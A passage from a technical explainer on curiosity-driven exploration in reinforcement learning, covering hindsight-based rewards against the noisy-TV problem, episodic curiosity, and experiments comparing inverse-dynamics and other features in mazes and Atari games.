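rⁱ = (1/λ)‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + ln[p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

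Here λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term disappears only if z contains everything unpredictable. The generator could copy the whole outcome into z, which would make every error zero and remove the incentive to explore. The second term prevents this by penalising any z that depends on the observation or the action. Both networks are trained to reduce the reward, while the policy is trained to increase it.

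For the ten-picture television, z can be the number of the channel drawn. After a press, z identifies the new picture, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the agent waits, the picture stays the same and the draw is hidden, so the generator has to pick a number at random. Then z is uniform whatever the agent does, and both terms are zero.

If the generator instead always copied the visible picture into z, z after waiting would match the picture already showing. The probability of z would be 1 instead of one tenth, and the second term would be ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so training would push the generator away from copying.

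Endless noise also produces no reward if z can hold all the new information. In the experiments, z had 256 numbers, so noise too detailed to fit in z could still produce some reward. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward disappears once the networks are fully trained, provided they can represent the correct solution.

The second term needs an estimate too, because the probabilities are unknown. Another network learns to distinguish the true z from K − 1 others taken from different transitions. This estimate cannot exceed ln K, so with small batches the penalty may be too weak to keep predictable information out of z. The agent would then lose reward for things it could still learn.

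Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts features produced by a slowly updated copy of its own encoder. In the small maze, the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself. When the idle action triggered noise, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly, while the hindsight version explored as well as it had without noise. When noise appeared at random on a quarter of the frames, the hindsight version took slightly longer to adapt but did equally well.

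They also tested Bank Heist, where the natural trap stopped BYOL-Explore's progress almost at once and the hindsight version scored far better. In Montezuma's Revenge, they made the game repeat the agent's previous action 10% of the time. With curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore stopped exploring almost immediately, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. These tests used three runs per method. In a broader comparison on ten hard games, the hindsight version did better in most of them, but with only one run each.

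### Counting steps instead of errors

Savinov and colleagues' episodic curiosity compares observations instead of predicting the next one. A network learns to judge whether two observations lie within about five steps of each other, and the agent uses it to compare each new observation with a memory of up to 200 from the current episode. The reward is α(0.5 − C), where C is close to 1 if the memory contains observations only a few steps away. A new channel is one step from the old one, so a press should give the agent a small negative reward whether there are ten pictures or endlessly many. With endless noise, however, the network has to recognise that pictures it has never seen are only a step apart. In DMLab, the method still lost a good part of its score when the agent could trigger noise.

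### What inverse-dynamics features still add

If the reward can handle noise, the features may no longer need to filter it. The papers behind these rewards mostly used other features, and only some of them tried different features with the same reward:

| Reward | Main features | Same reward with other features |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | Inverse-dynamics features | Raw observations |
| Disagreement | Random or pretrained features | No direct comparison |
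| AMA | Pixels or raw grid observations | Inverse-dynamics features in Bank Heist |
| LPM | Raw observations | No direct comparison |
| Hindsight | BYOL-Explore's features | No direct comparison |
| Episodic curiosity | Features trained to judge distance | Random features |

The clearest result comes from RIDE, whose agent solved none of the tasks when Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured change in the raw observations instead of the learned features. But RIDE depends on its features more than the other methods do, because it rewards the agent for every change in them. The comparison also leaves out random features, so it does not show that the features had to be trained on actions.

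The most relevant test for ICM is Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment in Bank Heist. They gave AMA's reward to an agent with inverse-dynamics features, using k = b = 1, and measured how much of the screen its car covered. The agent avoided the trap where ordinary ICM had got stuck, although its features were learned through the same kind of training.

It is harder to tell whether the features helped AMA. The pixel version also avoided the trap, but its five runs varied widely. Two did well, two did extremely well and one stopped exploring. Some of these agents learned that the police leave the car alone if it never robs a bank, which made their episodes very long. The two versions also used different networks and values of k. Mavor-Parker and colleagues did not report a test of the combined agent in Mario or Space Invaders with the added noise action.

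Without that noise action, curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features outperformed both pixel methods, including AMA, in both games. So the features can help even when there is no noise to filter, perhaps because a compact description is easier to predict.

Inverse-dynamics features should also help with noise that the agent cannot influence, even if the reward already accounts for it. In the Doom experiment, the patch of white noise would add about 59 to a pixel-error reward, give or take 2 from step to step. AMA can subtract the 59 but not the fluctuation, which is twice as large as the signal from a new corridor that adds 1 to the reward. The policy can average the fluctuation out over many steps, but it will learn more slowly. Features that left out the patch would remove the fluctuation as well.

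The effect on LPM could be larger. Suppose learning the corridor cuts its error from 1 to 0.1. Without the patch, the reward for this is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. With the patch, the total error falls only from 60 to 59.1, so the reward is 0.015. The noisy wall in the 3D maze did not hurt LPM in this way, but the agent could see that wall only from some positions. The flickering maze in Never Give Up supports filtering, since training the features on actions improved the results there with the same reward formula.

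With inverse-dynamics features, LPM could also reward mere changes in feature scale. If training halved all the feature values and the forward model adjusted, the squared error would fall to a quarter, and LPM would give a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.4 on every transition until the error model caught up, although the agent had learned nothing. Hou and colleagues avoid this by predicting observations, which do not change scale during training.

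A better reward also cannot recover information that the features have discarded. In the ring of twelve tiles, features that record only the floor colour cannot distinguish the blue room from the red one. Five forward models would agree in the blue room, a progress reward would have no improvement to measure, and there would be nothing for hindsight to explain. RIDE would give larger rewards in the blue room only if its visit counts used the full observation.

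Good results may not require training on actions either. Savinov and colleagues' method kept much of its advantage when they replaced its trained encoder with a random one and left the rest unchanged. Without a task reward, coverage fell from 475 to 392, still about twice the plain agent's 191. In the Very Sparse task, the score fell from 24.7 to 16.2, compared with 8.6 for the plain agent. A similar test for inverse-dynamics features would run AMA, LPM or hindsight on pixels, random features and inverse-dynamics features in turn, with each kind of noise.
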